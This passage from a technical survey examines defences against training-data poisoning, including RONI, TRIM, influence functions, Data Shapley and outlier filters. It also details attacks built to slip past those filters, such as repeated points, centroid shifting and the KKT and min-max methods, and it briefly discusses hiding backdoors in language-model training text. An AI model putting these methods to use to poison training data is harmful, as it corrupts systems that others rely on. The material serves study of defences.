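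In the experiments, the poison raised one model's error on house prices to 60 times its original level. After RONI cleaned the data, the error was 18% higher than with the poison left in. TRIM brought the error to within 1% of its original level and took 0.02 seconds, compared with 15.7 seconds for RONI. Jagielski and colleagues explain that a single point in a regression, unlike a dictionary-attack message, has too little effect for RONI to detect.

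This is good evidence that RONI fails when each poisoned point does little harm, but weaker evidence that TRIM would withstand an adaptive poisoner. The researchers designed their strongest attack to do the most harm to a model with no defence, so they did not optimise it to keep residuals small. TRIM also requires the value of p, which a real defender would have to guess.

### Rejecting client models in federated learning

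In federated learning, many devices train models on their own data and send them to a server, which combines them into one global model. The server never sees the training data, so it can test each device's model but not individual training items.

Fang and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, adapted RONI for this purpose. For each device in each round, the server combines the devices' models with and without that device's model and measures the error rates of both results on a small validation set. It then drops the c models that raise the error rate most, where c is the assumed maximum number of compromised devices. A second version compares loss, which measures how much probability the model gives to the correct answer and so can change even when the number of errors does not. The paper credits RONI for the first version and TRIM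 for the second, although both versions compare models with and without a contribution, as RONI does.

The researchers tested both versions on handwritten digits, with 100 devices and 100 validation images. Twenty of the devices were compromised and sent models designed to push the global model in the opposite direction from honest training. The server combined the models using one of three rules. Krum picks the model closest to its neighbours, the trimmed mean discards extreme values of each parameter before averaging, and the median takes the middle value of each parameter. The table shows the global model's error rate.

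| Combining rule | No attack | Attack | Attack, rejection by error rate | Attack, rejection by loss | Attack, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 14% | 72% | 62% | 58% | 48% |
| Trimmed mean | 12% | 23% | 21% | 12% | 12% |
| Median | 13% | 19% | 25% | 13% | 14% |

Krum was tested against an attack designed for it, while the trimmed mean and the median were tested against an attack designed for the trimmed mean. Rejection by loss removed all the damage to both the trimmed mean and the median. Rejection by error rate did much less, and it made the results for the median worse, which Fang and colleagues attribute to the rejection of honest models. The difference is probably because one device out of 100 will usually change the loss a little but may not change the classification of any validation image.

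Under Krum, the error rate was still 48% even when both tests were used together. Krum selects only one model, so if a compromised model is left out, Krum may select another that is almost identical, and the comparison then shows little change. The attackers in these experiments did not try to evade the rejection step, so an adaptive poisoner might do better against all three rules.

### Estimating influence without retraining

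Every version of RONI so far retrains a model, or at least recombines models, for each item, source or target it tests. Suciu and colleagues did not run it on their image classifier because it would have needed more than 50,000 neural networks for each threshold.

A test that needs much less computation checks how plausible a new item is under the current model. *Defending against Poisoning Attacks in Online Learning Settings*, by Collinge, Lupu and Muñoz-González (2019), applies this test to a model that learns continuously. Their filter rejects an item if the model gives its label a probability below 0.1. When they poisoned a classifier of handwritten digits, its error rate in distinguishing 6s from 9s rose from 12% to 25% without the filter but did not rise with it. They say the 2008 defence for spam filters inspired the method, but their filter measures how surprising an item is, not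 how much it harms performance on held-out data. It would therefore accept poison with plausible labels, and they expect attackers to turn to subtler methods.

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, kept the question that RONI asks but estimated the answer from a single trained model. An influence function estimates how the model would change if one training item counted slightly more or less. Removing an item from a training set of n items is the same as reducing its weight by 1/n. The estimated change in the loss on a test item is then

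change in loss ≈ (1/n) · g_testᵀ · H⁻¹ · g_item

Here g_item is the gradient of the loss on the training item, which shows how that loss responds to a small change in each parameter, and g_test is the corresponding gradient for the test item. H is the Hessian, a table of the loss's second derivatives averaged over the training data, which measures how quickly the average loss rises as the parameters move from their trained values. A negative result means that removing the item would lower the test loss, so the item is harmful.

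The formula replaces retraining with two approximations. It treats the training loss near the current parameters as a quadratic curve and takes one step towards the new minimum. It then assumes that the test loss changes in proportion to that step. Suppose a model predicts the average of its training data, and its loss is the squared error. Ninety-nine items average 10 and the hundredth is 60, so the model predicts 10.5. For a test item of 8, removing the hundredth item lowers the loss from 6.25 to 4, a change of −2.25. The formula estimates −2.48 without computing a new average.

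For a model with a million parameters, H would have a trillion entries. Koh and Liang avoid building it by estimating the product of H⁻¹ and g_test directly from a sample of the training data. A defender can make this estimate once for the average loss on a whole held-out set, and then needs only one gradient and one multiplication for each training item. The defender therefore trains one model instead of RONI's 100,000 filters.

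Koh and Liang checked the estimates on a simple classifier of handwritten digits. They chose a test image it had got wrong and retrained it without each of the 500 most influential training images, one at a time. The actual changes in loss closely matched the predictions. The theory assumes that training has reached the minimum of a bowl-shaped loss. This is not true of most neural networks, but they report that the estimates are still informative for such models. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) applies the formula to language-processing models to trace predictions back to training examples. Its positive scores mean that removing the example would make the model less confident in its prediction.

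These checks do not show that influence functions can find poison. RONI measures an item's effect on small models trained on other data, while an influence function estimates its effect on a model that has already learned from all the poison. If that model fits the poison well, the loss on each poison item is nearly flat, so g_item is close to zero and the item appears harmless. The formula also estimates the effect of removing only one item at a time, so when many similar items do the same harm, each may seem to matter little. Attackers can also use influence functions, and Koh and Liang used them to design poisoned training images.

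Koh and Liang trace the method to robust statistics of the early 1980s. It resembles RONI because both are used to answer the same question, not because it was derived from RONI.

### Data Shapley

An item's effect depends on what else is in the training set. RONI measures the effect in small training sets of one size, and an influence function estimates it in the full set. Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, averages the effect over training sets of all sizes. It adapts a rule from game theory for dividing a group's earnings fairly among its members.

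Let V(S) be the held-out accuracy of a model trained on a set S. The marginal contribution of item i to S is V(S with i) − V(S). For a training set of n items, the Data Shapley value of i is

φ(i) = (1/n) · [m₀(i) + m₁(i) + … + m₍ₙ₋₁₎(i)]

where mₖ(i) is the average marginal contribution of i over all sets of k other items. The 2008 version of RONI, with its training sets of 20 messages, estimates a single term of this sum, m₂₀.

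Suppose there are three training items, A, B and C, and a model trained on nothing is right 50% of the time.

| Training set | A | B | C | A, B | A, C | B, C | A, B, C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out accuracy | 70% | 60% | 60% | 90% | 70% | 60% | 74% |

Adding C to A leaves accuracy at 70%, and adding C to B leaves accuracy at 60%, so m₁(C) is 0. The other terms are calculated the same way.

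| Item | Added to nothing (m₀) | Added to one item (m₁) | Added to two items (m₂) | Data Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +20 | +20 | +14 | +18 |
| B | +10 | +10 | +4 | +8 |
| C | +10 | 0 | −16 | −2 |

The three values add up to 24, the total gain from 50% to 74%. RONI with a training set of one item would measure no harm from C and keep it, although dropping C from the full set would raise accuracy from 74% to 90%. Data Shapley gives C only a small negative value, because C is useful when there is little other data. A defender ultimately cares about C's effect on the full training set, which averaging over all sizes can hide.

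An exact calculation requires training a model on every possible subset. The number of subsets grows from eight for three items to more than 10³⁰ for 100 items, so practical versions estimate the values from random samples. Even then, they usually train far more models than RONI does.

### Choosing training data for language models

Developers of language models ask a similar question when they decide which web text to train on. Two methods from 2024 choose text by its estimated effect on a reference task, which serves as the held-out set. DsDm (Engstrom, Feldmann and Madry) estimates how including each candidate text would change a model's performance on chosen tasks, and keeps the texts with the best estimates. MATES (Yu, Das and Xiong) measures how some texts affect the model during training, then trains a small model to predict the effect of the rest. It updates these predictions as training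 proceeds, because a text that helps early on may be of little use later.

Both methods aim to get a better model from the same amount of computing, not to keep out poison. Like RONI, they score data by its effect on a chosen test, but this doesn't show that they would stop an attack. A backdoor is a response that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger. A reference task made of general questions would be no more likely to reveal one than ordinary held-out mail is to reveal a focused attack. Choosing the best texts instead of rejecting the worst could even help a poisoner who knows the reference task and hides the poison in text written to score well on it. StingRay showed that attackers can select poison by measuring its effect on a copy of the victim's model. To do the same with an estimated score, an attacker would need a similar language model and a good guess at the reference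 task.

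## Removing outliers before training

An outlier filter scores each item only by how far it lies from the rest of the data, so unlike RONI and its successors, it needs no held-out set and trains at most one extra model. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* explains the reasoning behind such filters. Poison that looks like clean data would hardly change what a model learns, so an attacker has to make it different, and removing the most unusual items should therefore remove the poison.

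### Eskin's mixture model

Eskin (2000), in *Anomaly Detection over Noisy Data using Learned Probability Distributions*, proposed a method of this kind for data that nobody has cleaned. It treats the data as a mixture from two sources. With probability 1 − λ, an item comes from a majority distribution M, which a learning program estimates from the data. With a small probability λ, it comes from an anomalous distribution A, which is usually uniform, meaning that every possible item is equally likely. The method sorts the items into two sets:

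1. Put every item in the majority set and fit M to it.
2. Move one item to the anomalous set and calculate how much the log-likelihood of the whole data set rises.
3. If it rises by more than a chosen threshold, leave the item there and refit M to the items that remain. Otherwise, put the item back.
4. Do the same for every other item, then train the final model on the majority set.

The log-likelihood measures how well the two distributions, and this division of the items between them, account for the data:

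LL = |M|·ln(1 − λ) + Σ ln P_M(x) + |A|·ln λ + Σ ln P_A(x)

Here |M| and |A| are the numbers of items in the two sets. The first sum runs over the majority set and the second over the anomalous set. If refitting M changes little else, moving an item x changes the total by about

ln[λ·P_A(x)] − ln[(1 − λ)·P_M(x)]

Suppose a log holds 100,000 events of 100 possible kinds, so that P_A is 0.01 for every kind. With λ = 0.01 and a threshold of zero, the method moves an event to the anomalous set if P_M is below about 0.0001, which means that its kind occurs no more than about ten times in the log. The method therefore removes the event if an attack leaves only one of a new kind, but keeps all of them in the training data if the attack leaves 20. As with micro-model voting, an attacker can get past the method by repeating the attack.

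Eskin's *Detecting Errors within a Corpus using Anomaly Detection* applied the method to the Penn Treebank, which contains 1.25 million words from *Wall Street Journal* articles, each tagged by hand with its part of speech. The method scored each tag by its probability given the word and the tags on either side, and it flagged 7,055 tags. Language researchers then judged 400 of the flagged tags, 100 drawn at random from each of the four least likely groups of 1,000.

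| Rank of flagged tag | Real errors | Correct tags | Unsure | Errors as a share of clear cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–1,000 | 63 | 28 | 9 | 69% |
| 1,001–2,000 | 36 | 54 | 10 | 40% |
| 2,001–3,000 | 18 | 70 | 12 | 20% |
| 3,001–4,000 | 41 | 50 | 9 | 45% |

The method is good at finding errors, since few tags in the corpus are wrong. But more than half of the clear cases were correct tags in unusual contexts. The score is also only a rough guide beyond the first thousand, because the fourth thousand had about twice as many errors as the third.

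A defender could correct suspect labels instead of deleting the items. For 145 of the 158 errors, the model's most likely tag was correct. But Eskin estimates that replacing the first 1,000 flagged tags would reduce the number of errors in the corpus by only 245, presumably because it would also change some correct tags to wrong ones.

Eskin's model assumes that annotators make mistakes at random. He notes that the method would miss a consistent disagreement between annotators, because the same error would appear throughout the corpus and look normal. Poisoned examples can also be consistent, so the method could miss them for the same reason.

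### Five filters and their scores

Later research on poisoning mostly uses simpler scores. *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* defines five outlier filters for a classifier with two classes, such as spam and ham. Each training example is a list of numbers x with a label y. For an email, the numbers might record which words it contains.

| Filter | What the defender calculates from the training data | Score of an item |
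|---|---|---|
| Distance to centroid | the average item of each class, μ₊ and μ₋ | ‖x − μ_y‖ |
| Slab | the same two centroids | \|(μ₊ − μ₋)ᵀ(x − μ_y)\| |
| Training loss | a model θ trained on all the data | the loss of θ on (x, y) |
| Low-rank subspace | the k main directions in which the data vary, as columns of a matrix B | ‖x − BBᵀx‖ |
| Nearest neighbours | nothing beyond the data themselves | distance from x to its k-th nearest neighbour |

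The defender calculates these quantities from all the training data, including any poison, and sets a threshold for each class, for example to discard the highest-scoring 5%. The items below the threshold form the feasible set, and the final model trains only on them.

The first filter treats every feature as equally important. The slab filter measures differences only along the line between the two centroids, because that direction separates the classes. It keeps the points between two parallel planes, hence the name. For a simple linear classifier, the loss filter is similar, but it learns the direction by training instead of taking it from the centroids.

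The subspace filter relies on features that tend to vary together. Suppose "invoice" and "payment" usually occur equally often in a set of emails. The main direction is then the line where the two counts are equal. A message with "invoice" three times and "payment" once is closest to the point (2, 2) on that line, so its score is the distance from (3, 1) to (2, 2), about 1.41. In its experiments, *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks* keeps enough directions to account for 95% of the data's total squared size.

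The nearest-neighbour filter, used there with k = 5, makes no assumption about the overall shape of the data. It keeps an item in a small, remote group if the group has enough members. This protects unusual legitimate mail that arrives in batches, but also poison that an attacker places close together.

Three of the filters need labels. An anomaly detector has only unlabelled traffic, so its operator could use the subspace filter, the nearest-neighbour filter or the distance to a single centroid.

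### How poison moves a centroid

A two-dimensional example shows when the first two filters work. Suppose a spam filter counts the links and prices in each message. The training data contain nine ham messages, one for each combination of one, two or three links with one, two or three prices, so the ham centroid is at (2, 2). The spam centroid is at (8, 2). The defender drops any ham message more than 4 units from the ham centroid.

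An attacker now gets messages with eight links and two prices into the training data, labeled as ham. The table shows how the scores depend on the number of these messages and on which data the defender uses to find the centroid.

| Data used to find the ham centroid | Centroid | Distance of poison | Distance of farthest legitimate ham | Slab score of poison | Highest slab score of legitimate ham |
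|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nine legitimate messages | (2, 2) | 6.00 | 1.41 | 36.0 | 6.0 |
| Nine legitimate, one poison | (2.6, 2) | 5.40 | 1.89 | 29.2 | 8.6 |
| Nine legitimate, five poison | (4.14, 2) | 3.86 | 3.30 | 14.9 | 12.1 |

The filter easily removes a single poison message, but five copies pull the centroid close enough that all five fall within the limit of 4, so the defender keeps them. Their slab score falls even faster than their distance from the centroid, because the poison also moves the two centroids closer together.

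A defender who dropped the farthest 10% of ham instead of using a fixed limit would remove only one of the five copies. But if the defender computed the centroid from the nine legitimate messages alone, the poison would stay at a distance of 6 no matter how many copies the attacker sent.

The two filters also give different results on ordinary mail. An order confirmation with two links and nine prices is at a distance of 7 from the original ham centroid, so the distance filter drops it. The slab filter keeps it because its slab score is 0, since the message differs from other ham only in a direction that does not separate ham from spam.

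### Filters fitted on trusted data

Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues (2018), in *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection*, gave the defender a set of trusted items for fitting the filter. Their method has four steps:

1. Have people check a sample of the data, and split it by class.
2. Fit an outlier detector to each class of trusted items.
3. Set each class's threshold at a chosen percentile of the trusted items' own scores, such as the 99th.
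4. Drop every untrusted item that scores above the threshold for the class it claims to belong to.

Paudice and colleagues tested outlier removal on Spambase, a public set of emails described by word frequencies, and on images of the handwritten digits 1 and 7. The attacker knew the classifier and all its training data, and repeatedly adjusted each poison item in the direction that most increased the classifier's error. The spam classifier was trained on 200 messages, so 20% poison meant adding 40 more. The table gives error rates on test data with thresholds at the 99th percentile.

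| Filter | Spam, no poison | Spam, 20% poison | Digits, no poison | Digits, 20% poison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11.2% | 19.5% | 3.7% | 39.1% |
| Distance to fifth-nearest trusted item | 11.4% | 11.4% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| Distance to nearest of 20 random trusted items | 11.3% | 11.6% | 3.9% | 7.0% |
| One-class support vector machine | 11.4% | 13.7% | 3.9% | 7.8% |
| Local outlier factor | 11.1% | 11.1% | 4.1% | 7.9% |

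A one-class support vector machine draws a boundary around most of the trusted items. The local outlier factor compares the density of items around a given item with the density around its neighbours.

On spam, the filter based on the fifth-nearest item left the error at 11.4% for every amount of poison, so it probably removed every poisoned message. On digits, the filters prevented most of the damage, but the error still nearly doubled. Comparing each item with only 20 random trusted ones worked almost as well as comparing it with all of them, which makes the method practical for large data sets.

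These results come from an attack that ignored the filter and kept moving the poison away from the legitimate data because this raised the classifier's error. Paudice and colleagues also tried a much cruder attack that only flips the labels of random training items. On spam with 20% poison, it raised the error to 18.0% without a filter, slightly less than the first attack. With the filter based on 20 random items, the error was 14.9%, compared with 11.6% for the first attack. Label flipping did more harm than the first attack when the defender used a filter, because a message with a false label is still an ordinary message and lies closer to the legitimate data.

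When the attacker instead flipped the labels that would cause the largest errors, the filter prevented much of the damage on digits but had limited success on spam. Paudice and colleagues conclude that researchers should test attacks against cleaning and training together, since the attack that does the most harm to an undefended classifier may be the easiest to filter out.

The amount of trusted data used in the experiments weakens the case for the method. The researchers describe the trusted set as a small fraction of the data, but it was as large as the training set, with 200 messages for spam and 800 images for digits. A defender with 200 checked messages could have trained on those alone, with no poison to filter out, and would probably have had an error close to 11%. The method would be more useful if a few hundred trusted items could clean many thousands of others, but the experiments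 did not test this.

*An Investigation of Data Poisoning Defenses for Online Learning* (2019) makes a similar assumption for models that learn continuously, namely that the defender sets up the distance or slab filter with clean data before the attack begins. The attacker knows the rule and its threshold but cannot change either. Because the filter is fixed, the attacker cannot move the centroids, but the filter may become outdated as legitimate data change.

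### A bound on the damage from any attack

Testing a defence against known attacks cannot rule out a stronger attack. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017) therefore calculated an approximate upper limit on the damage that any attack could do to a classifier trained on filtered data. They assumed an attacker who sees all n clean items, knows the defence, and adds εn items of any kind. With ε = 0.3, the attacker adds 30 items for every 100 clean ones, so poison makes up 23% of the combined set.

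The classifier is a support vector machine, which training fits by minimising the hinge loss. This loss is zero for an item well on the correct side of the boundary and at least 1 for any misclassified item. Suppose first that the attacker cannot affect the filter, so the feasible set is fixed. The argument then runs as follows:

1. The loss on poison is never negative, so the trained model's loss on the clean items is no greater than its total loss on the clean items and the poison together.
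2. Training finds the model with the lowest total loss, so that total is no greater than it would be for any other model θ.
3. The most that poison can add to the total for θ is εn times θ's loss at the worst point in the feasible set.

Dividing by n gives a limit that holds for every choice of θ:

average loss on clean data ≤ U(θ) = (average loss of θ on clean data) + ε · (largest loss of θ on any feasible point)

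Suppose some model has an average loss of 0.04 on clean data, and its loss is at most 0.2 anywhere in the feasible set. With ε = 0.3, U is 0.04 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.10. No attack that passes the filter can push the trained model's average loss on the clean data above 0.10. Since each misclassified item has a loss of at least 1, the trained model misclassifies at most 10% of the clean items.

To find a low limit, Steinhardt and colleagues start with any model and find the feasible point where its loss is largest. They adjust the model to reduce its loss on that point and on the clean data, then repeat the process with the new worst point. The lowest value of U they reach is the certificate. The worst points together form an attack, so an attacker can do at least as much damage as it causes. For a fixed filter and a large data set, the theory guarantees that this damage comes close to the limit.

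The certificate depends on two approximations. The data set must be large enough for the loss on test data to be close to the loss on training data, and the filter must not remove clean items that matter to the model. The calculation also requires clean data, which nobody can separate out once a system learns from real users, so the method is a tool for comparing defences at the design stage. Paudice and colleagues add that the bound applies to the loss used in training and may be far above the actual error rate.

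The limit also covers only the average loss. If a focused attack makes a filter block one important message out of 10,000, the error rate rises by 0.01 percentage points, and a certificate of 10% would allow a thousand such errors.

### Image sets and film reviews

Steinhardt and colleagues first gave the defender the true centroids of the clean data, which no real defender would know. An attack that succeeds even against this defender should worry anyone who has to estimate the centroids. They tested the distance and slab filters together on the digits 1 and 7, Dogfish (photographs of dogs and fish), and two text datasets.

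| Data set | Training items | Features per item | Poison added | Error without poison | Error after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 13,007 | 784 | 30% | 1% | 4% or less |
| Dogfish | 1,800 | 2,048 | 30% | 1% | 4% or less |
| IMDB film reviews | 25,000 | 89,527 | 3% | 12% | 23% |

On the image sets, none of the attacks tested raised the error above 4%, and the certified upper limits were 7% for the digits and 10% for Dogfish. On the IMDB reviews, which the classifier sorts into positive and negative, 750 poisoned reviews nearly doubled the error. The Enron set of 4,137 emails was also much easier to attack than the images.

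The difference comes from how widely each class spreads relative to the distance between the class centroids. The two digits have well-separated centroids, so a point close to the centroid of its labelled class can do little to mislead the classifier. The vocabulary of the reviews includes tens of thousands of words unrelated to whether the reviewer liked the film. These words spread legitimate reviews over a wide region without moving the positive and negative centroids further apart. The defender therefore has to allow large distances from the centroids, which gives the attacker room to add misleading reviews.

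The attack on text had to produce whole-number word counts, like those in real documents, which made the best attack harder to calculate. For both text sets, the damage the researchers achieved was far below the upper limit. The IMDB result shows that the filters can fail badly on text, but given this gap, the worst possible attack may be even stronger.

### An attack that moves the centroids

In practice, a defender without trusted data has to estimate the centroids from the poisoned set, which makes certification much harder. With a fixed filter, the worst attack on a given model is many copies of one point. When poison can change the filter, each poisoned item affects which others get through, so the calculation has to consider them all together. Half of one successful attack combined with half of another may fail, because neither half moves the centroids far enough. The best attack and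 the upper limit are then no longer guaranteed to nearly meet.

Steinhardt and colleagues showed that, for a two-class support vector machine, the worst poison for a given model needs at most four distinct points, which made a search possible. They could still certify that the image sets were safe with up to 5% poison, but with 30%, the attack was far more damaging than it had been against the true centroids.

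| Data set, 30% poison | Error, true centroids | Error, centroids estimated from poisoned data |
|---|---|---|
| Digits 1 and 7 | 4% or less | 40% |
| Dogfish | 4% or less | 22% |

On the digits, the attack placed almost all the poison at a single location. If all of it has the same label, it makes up more than a third of that class, like the five copies in the example with links and prices. The poison pulls its class's centroid towards itself, which rotates the line between the two centroids. The slab filter then measures distance along the rotated line, and the feasible set extends far beyond the other class's centroid, where the poison lies. The distance filter alone was too loose to remove it.

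Trusted data would prevent this attack, because the attacker could no longer move the centroids. So would a fixed rule, such as accepting only documents made up of approved words, which Steinhardt and colleagues mention. Neither would have protected the IMDB classifier, which failed even though the defender knew the true centroids. An attacker with 30% of the data is a strong assumption for most systems, but later attacks designed to pass all five filters needed only 3%.

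### The cost in rare legitimate data

A filter that discards a fixed share of each class removes legitimate data even when there is no attack. If a defender drops the most extreme 5% of a set with 10,000 legitimate messages and 300 poisoned ones, the filter removes 515 messages. Between 215 and 515 of those are legitimate, depending on how many poisoned messages the filter catches.

In the experiments by Paudice and colleagues, this loss had little effect on overall accuracy. On spam without poison, the error was 11.7% with the nearest-neighbour filter at a 90th-percentile threshold and 11.2% with no filter, a difference smaller than the variation between repeated runs. The effect was clearer on digits, where the error rose from 3.7% with no filter to 4.4% with the nearest-neighbour filter and 4.9% with the local outlier factor. The stricter threshold also had no visible benefit with 20%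 poison, where the nearest-neighbour filter gave an error of 7.9% at the 90th percentile and 7.0% at the 99th.

The certified filters may discard more legitimate data. Steinhardt and colleagues set each threshold at the 70th percentile of the clean data when they plot the feasible sets for digits and reviews, so either filter alone would discard 30% of legitimate items. The certificate does not account for this loss, because it assumes that the defender still trains on all the clean data.

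Removing outliers can cause many errors on a small group of legitimate messages while barely changing average accuracy. Suppose 2% of a company's legitimate mail is in Portuguese and the rest is in English. The Portuguese messages share few words with the English ones, so they lie far from the ham centroid, and an outlier filter that drops the farthest 5% of ham could remove them all. Even if the final spam filter then blocked every Portuguese message, its error on ham would rise by at most two percentage points. An outlier filter for network traffic would likewise drop rare legitimate jobs, as micro-model voting does.

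A nearest-neighbour filter would be less likely to remove the Portuguese messages, because they resemble one another. A defender could also fit a separate centroid for each language, but only after noticing that the group exists. The defender could raise the threshold without knowing about the group, but this enlarges the feasible set and so gives an attacker more options for poisoned points.

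## Poisoned points designed to pass outlier filters

An outlier filter limits where an attacker can put poison, but the attacker can still search the points that pass the filter for the most damaging ones. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang developed three such attacks in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses* (2018, later revised). Their strongest attack added 3% poison to a set of emails and raised a spam classifier's error from 3% to about 24%, even against the most effective of five outlier filters.

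### The attacker and the defender

The researchers describe poisoning as a game:

1. The attacker sees the clean training data, the test data and the defender's training procedure, and adds up to three poisoned items for every 100 clean ones.
2. The defender receives the mixture and fits an outlier filter to it.
3. The defender drops the 5% of items in each class that score highest.
4. The defender trains a linear classifier, usually a support vector machine, on the rest. The attacker wants its error on the test data to be as high as possible.

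The researchers tested each attack separately against the five filters described in the previous section and scored it by the lowest error it caused against any of them. An attacker who scores well doesn't need to know which of the five the defender will choose.

Adding 3% poison to the 4,137 Enron emails means adding 124 messages. If the two classes were equal in size and the attacker split the poison evenly between them, it would make up 2.9% of each class, and a filter that gave poison the highest scores would remove all of it. If the attacker instead put all the poison in one class, it would make up 5.7% of that class, and the same filter would leave about 14 poisoned messages in the training set.

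No person reads the data in this game, so the words in a poisoned email need not form sentences.

### Repeated points

A few added items can greatly change the scores that some filters assign. The nearest-neighbour filter here scores each message by its distance to the fifth-nearest item, so a single message far from all the others gets a high score. If an attacker instead adds six identical copies of that message, each copy has five neighbours at distance zero, so all six score zero.

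Repetition also helps an attacker evade the subspace filter, which keeps items that lie close to the main directions in which the data vary. A message whose feature vector has length 20 adds 400 to the data's total squared length, while 100 copies add 40,000, all in one direction. The filter is then more likely to treat that direction as a main one and give the copies low outlier scores.

The loss filter trains a model on all the data, then drops the items that the model fits worst. Fitting one odd message barely lowers the total loss. But if there are 100 copies of it, fitting one fits them all, so training is more likely to reduce their loss even when that raises the loss on some clean items.

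A defender could delete exact duplicates, but the attacker can add a little random noise to each copy so that the copies differ but stay close together. Repetition might also defeat some later filters, such as the one in *Not All Poisons are Created Equal* (Yang, Liu and Mirzasoleiman, 2022), which drops training images whose gradients are unlike those of other images in their class. Identical copies have identical gradients, so they would not look isolated. Yang and colleagues tested the filter on targeted attacks on deep networks, where each poisoned image is different.

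### Why two distinct points are enough

Koh and colleagues prove that concentrating the poison can change the model as much as using a more varied set of points for two common linear classifiers, support vector machines and logistic regression. If an attacker can produce a model with a given number of poisoned items, they can produce the same model with no more items than that, all of them copies of two distinct points, one in each class.

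The theorem assumes a fixed feasible set that is convex within each class, meaning that any point on the line segment between two allowed points of the same class is also allowed. Every filter here except the nearest-neighbour filter has a convex feasible set, and repeated points pass the nearest-neighbour filter anyway. The theorem also allows fractional copies of points, which an attacker would have to round to whole numbers.

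The proof starts from the fact that training stops where the gradients add up to zero:

λθ + (sum of gradients on clean items) + (sum of gradients on poisoned items) = 0

Here θ is the trained model and λ sets the strength of regularization, a penalty on large weights. The poison affects this equation only through the sum of its gradients, so any poison with the same sum produces the same model.

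In a support vector machine, an item with features x and label y, which is +1 or −1, has gradient −y·x if the model misclassifies it or classifies it correctly by only a narrow margin. An item classified correctly by a wide margin has a gradient of zero, so the attacker can leave it out. Suppose two poisoned messages have the same label, and their counts of "invoice" and "meeting" are (4, 0) and (0, 4). Their gradients have the same sum as the gradients of two copies of their average, (2, 2). The feasible set is convex, so it contains this average too. The attacker can therefore replace all the poison in each class with copies of its average.

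In logistic regression, points that the model fits badly have a larger effect, so the replacement is a weighted average. The researchers show that the attacker still needs no extra copies. For a support vector machine with k classes, the same argument gives k(k − 1) distinct points, or 90 for the ten digits.

The theorem doesn't account for the fact that a real filter changes when the attacker changes the poison. Koh and colleagues argue that concentrating the poison usually shifts the feasible set in the attacker's favour. They don't prove this, but they use experiments to show that concentrated poison passes the filter.

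### Staying within the distance and slab filters

Concentrating the poison does not defeat the distance and slab filters, because a small share of poison barely moves the class centroids. Even if all the poison is in one of two equal classes, 3% poison moves that class's centroid only 5.7% of the way towards the poison. In the earlier example with links and prices, the five copies moved the centroid 36% of the way.

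This stability also helps the attacker, who can predict the feasible set before adding any poison. The attack works as follows:

1. Fit the distance and slab filters to the clean data.
2. Find the poison within both filters' limits that most increases the loss on the test data.
3. Refit the filters to the clean data and the poison together.
4. Repeat the last two steps until the poison stops changing.

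Refitting raised the error on Enron by only a few percentage points, so the researchers skipped refitting in most of their experiments. The defender always fitted its filters to the poisoned data.

The attacker also has to turn the search's fractional word counts into whole numbers, rounding each one up or down at random with probabilities that preserve the average. Rounding makes a message more extreme, which can push it past the distance limit. For example, a message with a count of 0.1 for each of 100 words has a squared length of 1 before rounding but about 10 afterwards, because around ten of the words now have a count of 1. Koh and colleagues therefore constrain the expected distance after rounding. They also use each rounded message two or three times to keep the poison concentrated.

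### Three ways to find the poison

The second step is hard because the attacker has to know what model the defender would end up with for each possible set of poisoned points. Training a model for every candidate set would take far too long, so the researchers tried three approximations.

The influence attack improves the poison in small steps, using influence functions to estimate how moving a poisoned point slightly would change the trained model. The attacker moves each point in the direction that most increases the test loss, returns it to the nearest point in the feasible set if it has left, retrains the model and repeats. The estimates hold only for small moves, so the attack is slow and may get stuck at poison that no small change can improve.

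In the KKT attack, the attacker first chooses a bad model, called a decoy, and then looks for poisoned points that would lead the defender to train it. The attack is named after the Karush-Kuhn-Tucker conditions, which any optimum must satisfy. Here they amount to the equation above, with the decoy in place of θ. The attacker already knows the gradients on the clean data and needs two poisoned points whose gradients cancel them as nearly as possible. A standard solver can find these points quickly.

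Choosing the decoy is difficult because it should make many errors on the test data, but 3% poison cannot produce a model that fits the clean data very badly. Koh and colleagues made decoys by training on the clean data plus falsely labeled copies of selected test items. They tried 48 decoys on Enron and 18 on the IMDB film reviews, each with seven ways of dividing the poison between the classes, and kept the most damaging result. The best poison did not always reproduce its decoy exactly.

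The min-max attack replaces the test loss with the total loss on the clean and poisoned training data, so the attacker tries to raise the same quantity that training lowers. The attacker builds the poison from the feasible points with the highest loss, as Steinhardt and colleagues did when calculating their certificates in 2017.

The 2017 version of this attack works poorly when there is little poison. The model may keep fitting the clean data and leave the poison with a high loss, so the test error stays low and the loss filter removes the poison. The new version uses only points that have a low loss under a decoy model. These points pull the trained model towards the decoy, and as it gets closer, their loss falls enough for them to pass the loss filter.

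### How much damage the attacks did

The next table gives the lowest error each attack caused against any of the five filters, with 3% poison and no refitting. The last column shows how long the attacker needed to find poison that raised the error on Enron to 17%.

| Attack | Error on Enron emails | Error on IMDB reviews | Time to reach 17% on Enron |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9% | 11.9% | |
| Influence | 18.3% | too slow to run | 286 minutes |
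| KKT | 22.5% | 27.8% | 27 seconds |
| Min-max | 23.7% | 29.2% | 28 minutes |

The headline figures of 24% and 29% both come from the min-max attack. With refitting, the influence attack produced a higher error on Enron than the 18.3% in the table, but the figure is 21% in the paper's text and 23% in a figure caption. Random rounding makes the results vary somewhat, so small differences between the attacks may mean little.

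The min-max attack also worked with more than two classes. On all ten handwritten digits, it raised the error from 7.5% to 13.7% against the loss filter and to 15.2% against the distance filter.

On Enron, 124 poisoned messages caused about 215 additional errors among 1,035 test messages. The damage was this large because support vector machines minimise the hinge loss, which has no upper limit. A poisoned message with a hinge loss of 10 counts as much as ten messages with a loss of 1. Support vector machines use this loss because minimising the number of errors directly is very hard to compute. If training did minimise errors directly, three poisoned items for every 100 clean ones could cause at most three more errors on those 100. A model that made more than three additional errors would do worse overall than the best model for the clean data, even if that model got all three poisoned items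 wrong.

### Why older attacks failed

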